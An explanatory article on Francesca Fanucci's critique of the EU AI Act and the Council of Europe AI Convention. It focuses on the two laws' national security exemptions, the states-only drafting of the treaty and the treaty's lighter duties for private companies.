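# Francesca Fanucci's critique of the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

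## Who Francesca Fanucci is and which two laws they criticise

Francesca Fanucci is an Italian and British lawyer who works on how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect human rights and civil society. They are a senior legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a non-governmental organisation (NGO) in The Hague that works on law affecting civil society. They also represented a body of international NGOs in the committee that negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI.

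Fanucci criticises the European Union (EU) AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"). The AI Act is a regulation that sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU according to their risk. The Convention is a treaty under which states agree to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both received final approval in May 2024, four days apart. Fanucci's main objections are that both laws exempt national security and that the Convention is less strict with private companies than with public bodies.

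### Career and current posts

Fanucci has worked in international and EU law for over 20 years, according to *Francesca Fanucci*, their contributor biography on Just Security, a US website about law and security. At ECNL they lead work on how civil society organisations can use EU law to defend fundamental rights and "civic space", the room people have to organise, protest and speak. They also press for rules on new technologies at national, regional and global level.

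Fanucci advised an intergovernmental body on neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or alter brain activity, before advising one on AI. They belonged to a group of experts that helped the jurists' committee of the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, write its first declaration on neuroscience, neurotechnology and human rights, dated August 2021. As with AI, the work raised the problem of how to apply existing human rights to a technology that the drafters of those rights did not have in mind.

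At the Council of Europe, Fanucci has represented the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), the body through which international NGOs take part in the organisation's work. The biography lists seats on the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which negotiated the Convention, and on a committee of experts on generative AI (AI that produces text and images) and its impact on freedom of expression.

Some of this is out of date. The undated biography describes the CAI seat in the present tense, but the CAI's mandate expired at the end of 2025. The expert committee has probably finished too, since International Journalism Festival's *Giulia Lucchese*, a profile of a Council of Europe legal adviser, dates the organisation's guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression to 2024–2025. Simon Mathijssen, not Fanucci, represented CINGO at the CAI's last plenary in November 2025, according to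 the Council of Europe's *List of participants* (2025).

Fanucci then returned as a representative of CINGO. The Council of Europe's attendance list includes them in that role at the April 2026 first meeting of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over the CAI's work that year. CDNET promotes the Convention that Fanucci criticised and acts as its custodian until the states that join it set up their own conference, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*.

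### What a seat in the CAI allowed

The CAI was a committee of governments. Under the Council of Europe's terms of reference, each member state had one vote, and the organisation paid the travel costs of one representative per state. NGOs took part as "observers", a category that also included companies and universities. The Council of Europe allowed observers to send people to meetings, but without a vote and at their own expense.

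CINGO's position was slightly different because, as one of the Council of Europe's own structures, it counted as a "participant", alongside bodies such as the Parliamentary Assembly, and its costs came out of its institutional budget. It had no vote either. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) keep the same arrangement for CDNET. Fanucci was therefore not strictly an observer, though the word gives a fair idea of the role. They could attend the plenaries, follow the drafts and argue for changes, but the governments made the decisions.

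In January 2023 NGOs, both participants and observers, lost access to the smaller group that drafted the treaty. The Council of Europe has since described 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as "actively involved" in the treaty's development, but that figure doesn't show how much of the text any of them changed.

### The AI Act

The EU can make laws that are binding in all 27 of its member states. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly to companies and public authorities without each national parliament first passing its own version. It is modelled on product safety law, which sets conditions for selling goods such as toys and lifts. The Act sets conditions for placing an AI system on the market, and they become stricter as the risk increases.

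The Act's top tier covers practices it bans, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which are allowed but carry most of the Act's duties. These include many systems for hiring, education, border control and policing. A third group, which includes chatbots, mainly has transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face few new obligations. The Act has separate rules for the large general-purpose models on which many products run.

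Duties also differ between providers and deployers. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while the deployer uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who uses it is the deployer. The firm must manage risks, document the system and test it before sale. The employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell workers about it. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

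Under Article 99 of the Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public authorities can be fined, which is a notable gap for anyone worried mainly about the state.

Lawyers disagree about whether product safety was the right model. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, notes the concern that the EU developed product safety techniques for dangers to health and safety, whereas many risks of AI concern ethics and rights. For example, testing whether a toy contains lead is easier than testing whether a system for allocating police patrols is compatible with freedom of assembly.

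### The Convention

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which its court in Strasbourg applies. The Council of the EU is a different body, where ministers from EU member states vote on laws like the AI Act.

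The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to ratify them. States outside Europe can also join the AI Convention, and several, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it, as did the EU.

A framework convention is a treaty that lays down broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion over how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of this form to a feasibility study of December 2020. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete obligations and given rights to individuals and companies. The study's reasons for preferring a framework convention were that detailed duties might be premature, states would be readier to sign, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

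The Convention lists what governments must achieve. States that join must take measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, make sure that victims of human rights violations have a remedy, and set up independent oversight. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The Convention has no risk categories of its own and no fines. A Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the states that join, will review how far they have complied.

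Stoyanova does not think that the treaty's lack of risk levels makes its obligations weaker. In their view, the levels are missing because the treaty is more abstract, and human rights law can supply some of the content that the text leaves open. But they also find, from the published drafts, that the concrete level of protection fell during the negotiations. These findings are compatible, because a broad principle can require a lot if courts and governments read it generously, even though it gives a person who wants to challenge a particular system less text to rely on.

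### Two negotiations at once

The Council of Europe started first and set up a preparatory committee in 2019. From 2021 the two processes ran side by side. The dates for the Convention below come from the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* and from *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a running record by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that was an observer in the CAI.

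| Date | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | |
| December 2021 | | Preparatory committee sets out possible elements of a treaty |
| April 2022 | | CAI holds its first plenary, in Rome |
| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | |
| Early 2023 | | CAI releases a "zero draft" |
| June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position | |
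| July 2023 | | CAI publishes a consolidated working draft |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political deal | |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the text | CAI holds its last negotiating plenary |
| May 2024 | Member states give final approval (21 May) | Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty (17 May) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| September 2024 | | States and the EU begin to sign, in Vilnius |

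The overlap gave governments a reason to keep the texts aligned, and they did so in places. For example, the Convention's definition of an AI system matches the one in the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the "digital omnibus on AI", with the stated aim of simplification.

### How the two laws fit together

In 2023, before either text was final, Fanucci and Connolly wrote a blog post for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*. They were fairly hopeful, saying that the two laws might overlap on some issues but would "essentially complement each other". The AI Act would harmonise the EU's market in AI systems, and the Convention would hold AI to international standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they worried that both laws might leave out the same things.

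The EU later decided to apply the Convention in a way that limits how far one law can make up for gaps in the other. In its August 2024 decision on signing the treaty, which Stoyanova quotes, the Council of the EU stated that the EU will implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Convention allows this because, under Article 27, EU member states apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided that they respect the treaty's object and purpose. If the AI Act leaves a use of AI unregulated, only another EU law, such as the rules on data protection, can fill the gap.

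Nineteen members of the Council of Europe are not in the EU. The AI Act applies to their companies mainly when they sell into the EU or when the output of their systems is used there. If the governments of these countries ratify the Convention, it matters more than the Act for what they do at home.

The AI treaty could also have an effect through the European Court of Human Rights, which often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide the Court's interpretation. That would give the principles a force that a conference of government officials is unlikely to provide, but it depends on future judgments.

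### Which texts are Fanucci's

Fanucci, their employer and the coalitions around them often make similar arguments, so it is easy to credit one with another's words. Fanucci's name is on the 2023 blog post, a 2024 report about enforcing the AI Act, and statements to the press about the Convention. Catherine Connolly, who managed research on automated decisions at Stop Killer Robots, co-wrote the blog post, and its call for a new treaty on autonomous weapons is that campaign's demand. One of the post's sharpest passages, which warns that governments could revive banned AI systems in the name of national security, is quoted from an earlier ECNL text.

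ECNL publishes many texts without a named author, including *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU*. In it, ECNL says it contributed to the AI Act's bans on the most harmful systems, and objects to "far-reaching exceptions" for law enforcement, migration and national security. Because ECNL lobbied with several coalitions, its own contribution to the bans is hard to measure.

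Other texts give the positions of groups. On 4 July 2023, a group of organisations in the CAI wrote to its chair and secretariat asking, among other things, for a treaty without blanket exemptions, which take a whole field such as national security out of a law with no case-by-case test. The letter appears in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, but it represents the position of all its signatories. That September, CINGO issued its own statement on national security. Fanucci was CINGO's representative in the negotiations, so the statement is good evidence of the position they had to defend there, but weaker evidence of what they would have written under their own name.

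## The national security exemptions in both laws

The AI Act and the Convention both exempt national security and defence. The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for those purposes. The Convention lets each state choose whether to apply it to national security, on the understanding that the state still follows human rights law. It excludes national defence without that condition.

Fanucci, ECNL and CINGO objected to blanket exemptions while both laws were still in draft. ECNL and CINGO accepted that governments may limit rights to protect national security, but wanted them to justify each limit as necessary and proportionate.

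### What the final texts exempt

Article 2(3) of the AI Act has three parts, which Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* sets out with the 2026 amendments. First, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Third, it does not apply to systems from outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. The exclusions hold "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so they cover private contractors as well as intelligence services.

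The word "exclusively" limits the exemption less than it seems to. According to the last sentence of recital 24, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, a system sold for civilian or police purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. The Act can therefore apply to software when the police use it but not when an intelligence service uses the same software.

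The treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024) has two exemptions. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and must respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the Convention without any such condition.

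The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty makes the proviso more specific. Security activities that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Convention still covers dual-use systems, which have both security and civilian uses, when they are intended for purposes other than national security. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a government could dispute these limits.

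Article 3(2) exempts national security activities from all of the Convention's own duties, such as assessing risks and providing oversight, but not from human rights law.

### ECNL's argument from EU law

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act exempted only military systems. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in late 2021, then proposed a compromise text that extended the exemption to national security. ECNL responded in March 2022 with a paper, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which lists no individual author. Seven other organisations endorsed it, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights.

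The Slovenian text justified the exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. ECNL responded by citing *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, about national rules on keeping communications data. In paragraph 99, the Court accepted that states define their own security interests, but held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". In paragraph 135, it defined national security for the first time. The term covers preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population.

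ECNL also argued that the AI Act would leave security policy to the states because it is a market law. Most of the Act's requirements are basic, such as accuracy and security. In ECNL's view, exempting some buyers would split the market and risk putting unreliable systems into the most sensitive settings.

The exemption also relies on governments being able to separate national security from policing. ECNL cited a 2014 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities that the work of intelligence services was more "intertwined" with law enforcement than ever. It added that developers do not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat. ECNL concluded that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security.

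ECNL's main example was Pegasus, the spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. It was nominally a tool for national security, but governments reportedly used it for ordinary law enforcement too. Fanucci and Connolly use the same example and list journalists, lawyers, academics and political dissidents among the people whose phones governments hacked. The case is good evidence that governments apply the national security label too broadly, but weaker evidence about the AI Act, because neither ECNL nor Fanucci and Connolly show that Pegasus is an AI system.

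In one of its two proposed changes to Article 2(3), ECNL accepted an exclusion for defence but limited it to systems for operations that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL considered the phrase "military purposes" too vague and asked, for instance, whether it would cover an army's use of facial recognition on a humanitarian mission.

ECNL's amendment would have made any national security exemption "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities that EU law already governs. ECNL said each exemption should be strictly necessary and proportionate, but it did not write that requirement into the proposed article, so judges would have had to find it in other EU law.

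*La Quadrature du Net* supports ECNL less firmly than the two quoted paragraphs suggest. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024) notes that the Court left purely governmental activities, with no private company involved, to the states, a part of the judgment ECNL did not discuss. Paragraph 99 prevents a state from escaping an EU law that covers its conduct, but Article 2(3) excludes the conduct from the AI Act in the first place. The judgment strongly supports the view that the EU could have regulated much of this field, but it less clearly supports the view that the EU had to.

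Vogiatzoglou thinks Article 2(3) of the AI Act arguably contradicts the case law, because it exempts private actors as well as governments. In Vogiatzoglou's view, the case law would prevail because it ranks as primary law, above a regulation such as the Act.

### Korff's opinion for ECNL

In October 2022 ECNL published a more far-reaching opinion that it had commissioned from Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022) relied on *La Quadrature du Net* and a judgment on the EU's air passenger data rules. Korff read the passenger judgment as finding that AI systems whose results nobody can explain or challenge violate the right to an effective remedy. He argued that the AI Act should therefore ban such systems from any decision that significantly affects people's rights. He applied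 this to military systems as well, though the judgment was about passenger data.

Private firms and EU bodies such as the police agency Europol exchange data with national security agencies. Korff also worried that people could use these exchanges to avoid the AI Act, and wanted rules to prevent that.

Korff found no justification for any defence exemption, and wanted military AI that the Act did not ban to meet the same conditions as high-risk civilian systems. ECNL had accepted a military exclusion seven months earlier, but it adopted Korff's position in its summary of the opinion, writing that AI systems for military or dual use should not be exempt and warning of "a largely digital rights-free zone".

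### CINGO's argument about the treaty

CINGO based its case on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds every Council of Europe member. In its September 2023 statement, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, CINGO pointed out that the ECHR has no general exemption for national security. The ECHR allows governments to restrict certain rights, such as privacy and freedom of assembly, on national security grounds, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude in applying this test, known as the "margin of appreciation", but CINGO stressed that this is not a blanket exception.

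CINGO pointed out that the ECHR does not bind countries outside Europe, so defenders of the exemption could not count on it to cover everything the AI treaty left out. It named five such countries that were likely to ratify the treaty: Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, all of them except Mexico had signed, but no state had ratified.

CINGO gave the negotiators two drafting options:

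- **Leave national security out of the text.** National courts would then weigh it against human rights under the treaties that bind their country.
- **Mention it only as a ground for restricting rights.** Any restriction would need a clear basis in law and would have to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

The governments chose neither, although the proviso in Article 3(2) comes close to the second option. Because it refers to "applicable" law, it does not extend the ECHR to the United States or Japan. But CINGO notes that the main United Nations human rights treaties contain a similar test, and these also bind many states outside Europe. For the four countries on its list that signed, the larger loss is probably enforcement, since none of them is under the jurisdiction of the court in Strasbourg.

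After the treaty's adoption, Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, agreed with much of CINGO's case. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, they call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption and say it departs from the Strasbourg court's practice of weighing each restriction. They fear that states will invoke national security to avoid their obligations despite the proviso. But they acknowledge that the court has been inconsistent in how much latitude it gives governments on security. This means CINGO's wording would not have guaranteed strict scrutiny either.

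The defence exemption has a stronger formal basis. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters took its wording from the organisation's founding Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. Korff replied that the Council of Europe's human rights treaties have nevertheless applied to military activities, and called the proposed exemption a "fundamental retreat". Babická and Giacomin similarly argue that the ECHR must apply in wartime because it lets states suspend some rights then. This is a good reason to think the Statute did not force the drafters to exclude defence. It also means that armed forces remain subject to the ECHR despite Article 3(4).

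### The combined effect of the exemptions

In August 2023 Fanucci and Connolly warned that there would be a "huge regulatory gap" if neither the EU nor the Council of Europe set rules for AI in defence and national security. They conceded that each country could still pass its own laws, but thought that differing national rules would not be effective because defence policies are interconnected and have effects across borders. They wanted common minimum safeguards, including mandatory human rights impact assessments.

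Fanucci and Connolly took a stricter position on defence than ECNL's 2022 paper, which had accepted a narrower military exclusion. They opposed any blanket exemption, including for military uses, but did not go as far as Korff, who wanted the full high-risk regime to apply to military AI.

Fanucci and Connolly argue that much military AI has nothing to do with weapons and can also serve civilians. Systems that recognise threats on a battlefield can help driverless cars recognise dangers in the street, and the mapping of territory has a civilian counterpart in satellite navigation. A defence agency may sort job applications with the same kind of program as a company or university. They recall that Amazon's recruitment tool ended up favouring men, and ask why a military employer should escape the checks that apply to a civilian one.

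The final texts partly address this objection, because both laws still cover dual-use systems when they are used for civilian purposes. If a university ranks applicants with software that an army also uses, the AI Act applies to the university. It may not apply to the army if hiring soldiers counts as a defence purpose, even though applicants rejected by either one suffer the same harm.

### How much other law fills the gap

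Other laws still apply to much of what the two exemptions exclude. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place. That law has its own national security exclusions, but Vogiatzoglou argues that *La Quadrature du Net* limits them to purely governmental activities. If an intelligence service analyses data that an internet provider or a police force collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply. The ECHR also binds every EU member state.

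Data protection and human rights law make the gap left by the national security exemptions smaller than ECNL's warning about AI with "no special limitations or safeguards" implies, but they do not replace the AI Act. Data protection law doesn't cover systems that process no personal data, and it doesn't require providers to carry out the Act's checks before selling a system. Human rights law mostly depends on people complaining, and they rarely know that an intelligence service has watched them.

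Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the exemption will have much practical effect. Security agencies often depend on private developers, and a developer that supplies both the police and an intelligence service must either comply with the Act or build two versions. A version for national security alone may not be profitable. However, recital 24 lets an intelligence service buy the police version and use it outside the Act. The provider will have followed the Act's design and testing rules, but the bans and deployer duties will not apply to the intelligence service. The exemption will therefore probably affect governments' use of AI more than its development by companies.

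### An example: facial recognition at a protest

Suppose an intelligence service in an EU country buys a live facial recognition system solely to find terrorism suspects. The AI Act does not apply to the service or to the company that supplies the system for that purpose. If the images come from a private company's cameras, EU data protection law probably applies. If the state collects and analyses everything itself, the main limits are national law and the ECHR.

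A year later the police borrow the system to identify protesters who may have committed minor offences. The system no longer serves national security exclusively, so the Act applies. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, apart from listed exceptions. The Act's duties for high-risk biometric systems would not yet help the protesters, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final digital omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

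The government may then claim that the protest threatened national security. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a general risk of disorder would not be enough. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court distinguishes national security threats from tensions and disturbances that affect public security, even serious ones. Specific intelligence about a planned attack would give the government a much stronger case. But Article 2(3) does not require the government to prove or even announce its claim before using the system, so the claim will be tested only if someone discovers the use and challenges it.

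The result under the Convention is similar. The treaty covers ordinary policing of the protest, but a state that invokes national security need not apply it. The protesters would keep their rights to privacy and assembly under the ECHR in either case.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The EU left the national security exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged when it amended the AI Act in July 2026, though it changed two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

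The Council of Europe has since issued guidance on how existing human rights law applies to AI, the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An early draft listed national security among the areas that the Convention exempts. In February 2025, Czechia objected that this could suggest that public authorities had "a free hand", and proposed a sentence saying that national security activities must comply with international law, particularly the ECHR (Council of Europe, *Compilation of comments received*, 2025). The final Handbook states that the ECHR sets basic standards "including in areas that are not covered by the Framework Convention".

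ECNL took part in this work through CINGO and contributed to the chapter on law enforcement and public security. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* describes the handbook as the first policy framework to address the "national security loophole". That description is generous, because the handbook is practical guidance for officials and adds no new duties. It is also written mainly for Council of Europe member states, so it does little to address CINGO's concern about non-European countries.

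In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026), who are also ECNL staff, describe cases in which governments used national security to resist scrutiny. The Spanish organisation Civio sought the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused on national security grounds, but in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered it to give Civio access. In Serbia, which is outside the EU, the government gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services. Both cases support ECNL's claim that governments invoke national security in matters that have little to do with terrorism, although neither dispute was about Article 2(3).

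Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and then used facial recognition against protesters, which is closer to the example above. ECNL and two other organisations have urged the European Commission to bring infringement proceedings, which are legal action against a member state for breaking EU law. Prabu and Wisniak note that Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption by February 2026, so the case may depend on the Act's ban instead.

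Prabu and Wisniak recommend that civil society groups test the exemption in court. The groups could ask judges to apply the conditions from the data retention cases, including prior approval by a judge, time limits and proof that a threat is "genuine and present or foreseeable". Prabu and Wisniak leave open whether those rulings, which concern electronic communications, extend to AI systems.

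## The Convention's closed drafting, its rules for companies and Fanucci's verdict

Fanucci's other main objections are that the Convention treats companies more leniently than public bodies and that many of its duties are vague. Governments negotiated both points partly in meetings that Fanucci, as CINGO's representative, could not attend.

### The states-only drafting group

The committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty operated fairly openly. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes recall in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that civil society observers attended all its meetings for two years. In January 2023 its successor, the CAI, moved the drafting into a separate group that only potential signatories could join.

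That month the news outlet Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the change "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", a passage quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the CAI never formally agreed to the proposal. They said the Council of Europe's secretariat was under pressure from the US, whose signature it wanted, and recorded the proposal in the minutes as agreed.

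Hoxtell (2025) supports part of this account in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a later study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. Hoxtell draws on interviews about the negotiations and confirms that leaks were a concern, but attributes the exclusion to governments in general and holds the European Commission as well as the US responsible for limiting participation.

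The closed drafting group excluded companies and academics as well as NGOs, and it excluded CINGO despite its status as a participant. All of them could still attend the plenaries and comment on the drafts the CAI circulated. Hoxtell found that the timetable left them little time to do this properly, and that NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud to make sure governments acknowledged them. The drafting group's documents were confidential, which made it hard for representatives to consult their members, particularly for CINGO, which had to speak for many NGOs at once.

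According to Hoxtell, government officials defended the closed group because it was faster and let delegates speak more candidly. These are common concerns in treaty talks, where a delegate who suggests a compromise may face criticism at home before anyone has accepted it. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes replied that the Council of Europe had recently modernised its data protection convention with civil society taking part. They also thought that closed drafting conflicted with the CAI's terms of reference. The data protection example shows that open drafting can work, though governments were revising an existing treaty rather than writing the first one on a subject.

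The joint letter of 4 July 2023 protested against the exclusion. In the text published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, the signatories "deeply regret" that states had shut them out of both formal and informal drafting meetings. The letter also made four main demands, which the final treaty met only in part:

| Demand in July 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty across all sectors, without blanket exemptions | Binding, but with a lighter duty for companies and exemptions for national security and defence |
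| Mandatory, public impact assessments for public bodies and high-risk systems | States must have measures for assessing and documenting risks, but need not publish the results |
| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems | Each state decides for itself whether a use calls for a ban |
| Effective redress, independent oversight and enforcement | States must provide remedies and independent oversight, but the treaty has no court |

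NGOs had some influence from outside the drafting group. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement to assess impacts, the human rights proviso in the national security exemption and some wording in the explanatory report. Companies attended the plenaries much less after the CAI published its working draft in July 2023. By then, according to Hoxtell, they expected the treaty to create no new direct duties for them.

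### The dispute over companies

The "zero draft" covered only AI systems operated by the public sector. In September 2022 comments published by Statewatch, several delegations asked for the treaty to cover the private sector too, but the United Kingdom did not.

The US, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a state chose to include them (an "opt-in"). The Commission wanted it to cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them (an "opt-out"). Either option would have let a government leave its companies out, but with an opt-out it would have had to say openly that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell notes that the US wanted to avoid this embarrassment.

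The US also took this position because Congress had not passed a general AI law and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. US negotiators could therefore promise rules for the government and its contractors, but not for companies in general. The Commission argued that AI could threaten human rights whoever used it, so a treaty covering only the public sector would be too limited.

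The EU also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which was still unfinished. In August 2022 the Commission told EU governments to stop engaging in the talks, according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch cites. The Commission received its own mandate to negotiate only that November. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, later described the goal as a flexible convention "consistent with the AI Act".

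The EU had less reason to hold out for strict rules because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty said. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other member states, along with the Commission, considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. People in non-EU countries with no comparable law had the most to lose from a weaker treaty. On national security the roles were reversed, as US officials argued that the treaty should cover it and the Commission argued against.

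The talks reached a stalemate at the January 2024 plenary over whether the treaty should bind companies. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the US and its allies threatened not to sign if it did. The same week, a letter published by SIIA (2024), a US software industry association, urged the US Secretary of State to oppose binding standards for companies and warned against "relinquishing the US's regulatory authority to an unelected European body". That warning overstates the risk, because the US was free not to ratify the treaty.

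Some members of Congress wanted the US to be more ambitious. In a letter released by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, they asked the administration to promote treaty provisions that matched its domestic priorities, such as algorithmic transparency.

About 100 organisations, including ECNL and CINGO, signed an open letter to the negotiators titled "Do not water down our rights". It probably first circulated in January 2024, though ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) is dated 5 March. The signatories asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence, and warned that the draft risked giving companies "a free pass". Fanucci did not sign as an individual, but Korff and Vogiatzoglou did, so they were not neutral observers of the treaty.

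CAIDP sponsored a separate open letter in January 2024. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, hundreds of AI experts signed it.

### What Article 3(1) requires

The final text divides AI activities into two groups. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party (a state that has joined, or the EU) must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines public authorities broadly, from national governments to municipalities, and includes companies that work for them under contract. For example, if a city hires a software firm to run a program that looks for welfare fraud, the whole Convention applies to that work.

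Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private activity, such as a bank's use of AI to decide who gets a loan. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from this activity in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do so by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies, including those on transparency, remedies and risk assessment, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

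A party that chooses other measures still has several duties:

- It must act on the risks of private AI. The explanatory report says that merely acknowledging them is not enough, but it accepts existing laws, administrative steps and voluntary schemes as measures.
- It must keep to its existing human rights obligations.
- It must report on what it has done about companies within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

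Parties to the Convention have to address private-sector risks but can choose how, as the Commission's 2025 proposal for joining the treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor, states. The common claim that the Convention simply exempts companies is therefore wrong. Even Hoxtell writes at one point that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications, while describing the choice accurately elsewhere.

In practice, though, the lighter duty may come close to an exemption. If a government relies on a voluntary code, someone harmed by a company's system may have nothing to enforce. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect such governments to do more as their approach to regulating the private sector develops, but the treaty sets no deadline.

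### Norway and Ukraine

According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures instead.

Suppose private banks in Norway and Ukraine each use AI to reject a loan application, and each decision significantly affects the applicant's human rights. Once the treaty binds Norway, its government must ensure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. It must also have measures to assess and reduce the risks of the bank's system. Ukraine must address the same risks, but the treaty doesn't require it to guarantee the applicant any of these protections. It could rely on its existing discrimination law or on guidance for banks.

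If the bank is acting for a public authority, for instance by running a state loan scheme, both countries must apply the full Convention. Ukraine could also end up with stricter rules because it is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act if it joined.

### Verdicts on the treaty in 2024

Some of the criticism came from inside the negotiations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, took part in the CAI as a member of the EU delegation. On 11 March 2024, as the last plenary began, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity" and that its provisions were so general and largely declaratory that countries would inevitably apply them differently.

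The EDPS also pointed out that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the CAI's instructions, which were to write a "transversal" treaty. The final text formally avoids that contradiction by giving every party some duty regarding companies. It does not meet the EDPS's other main request, for "red lines" that prohibit the most dangerous uses outright. For these, the EDPS suggested following the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has an additional protocol against cloning human beings.

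PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, gave its opinion after the CAI had finished the text. It "warmly welcomed" the treaty but said that the different approach to the private sector "creates a significant loophole". It called on all member states to choose to apply the treaty fully to companies, and proposed several amendments, including a provision on health and the environment. The Assembly adopted the opinion unanimously but could only advise the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the treaty that May without a provision on health and the environment.

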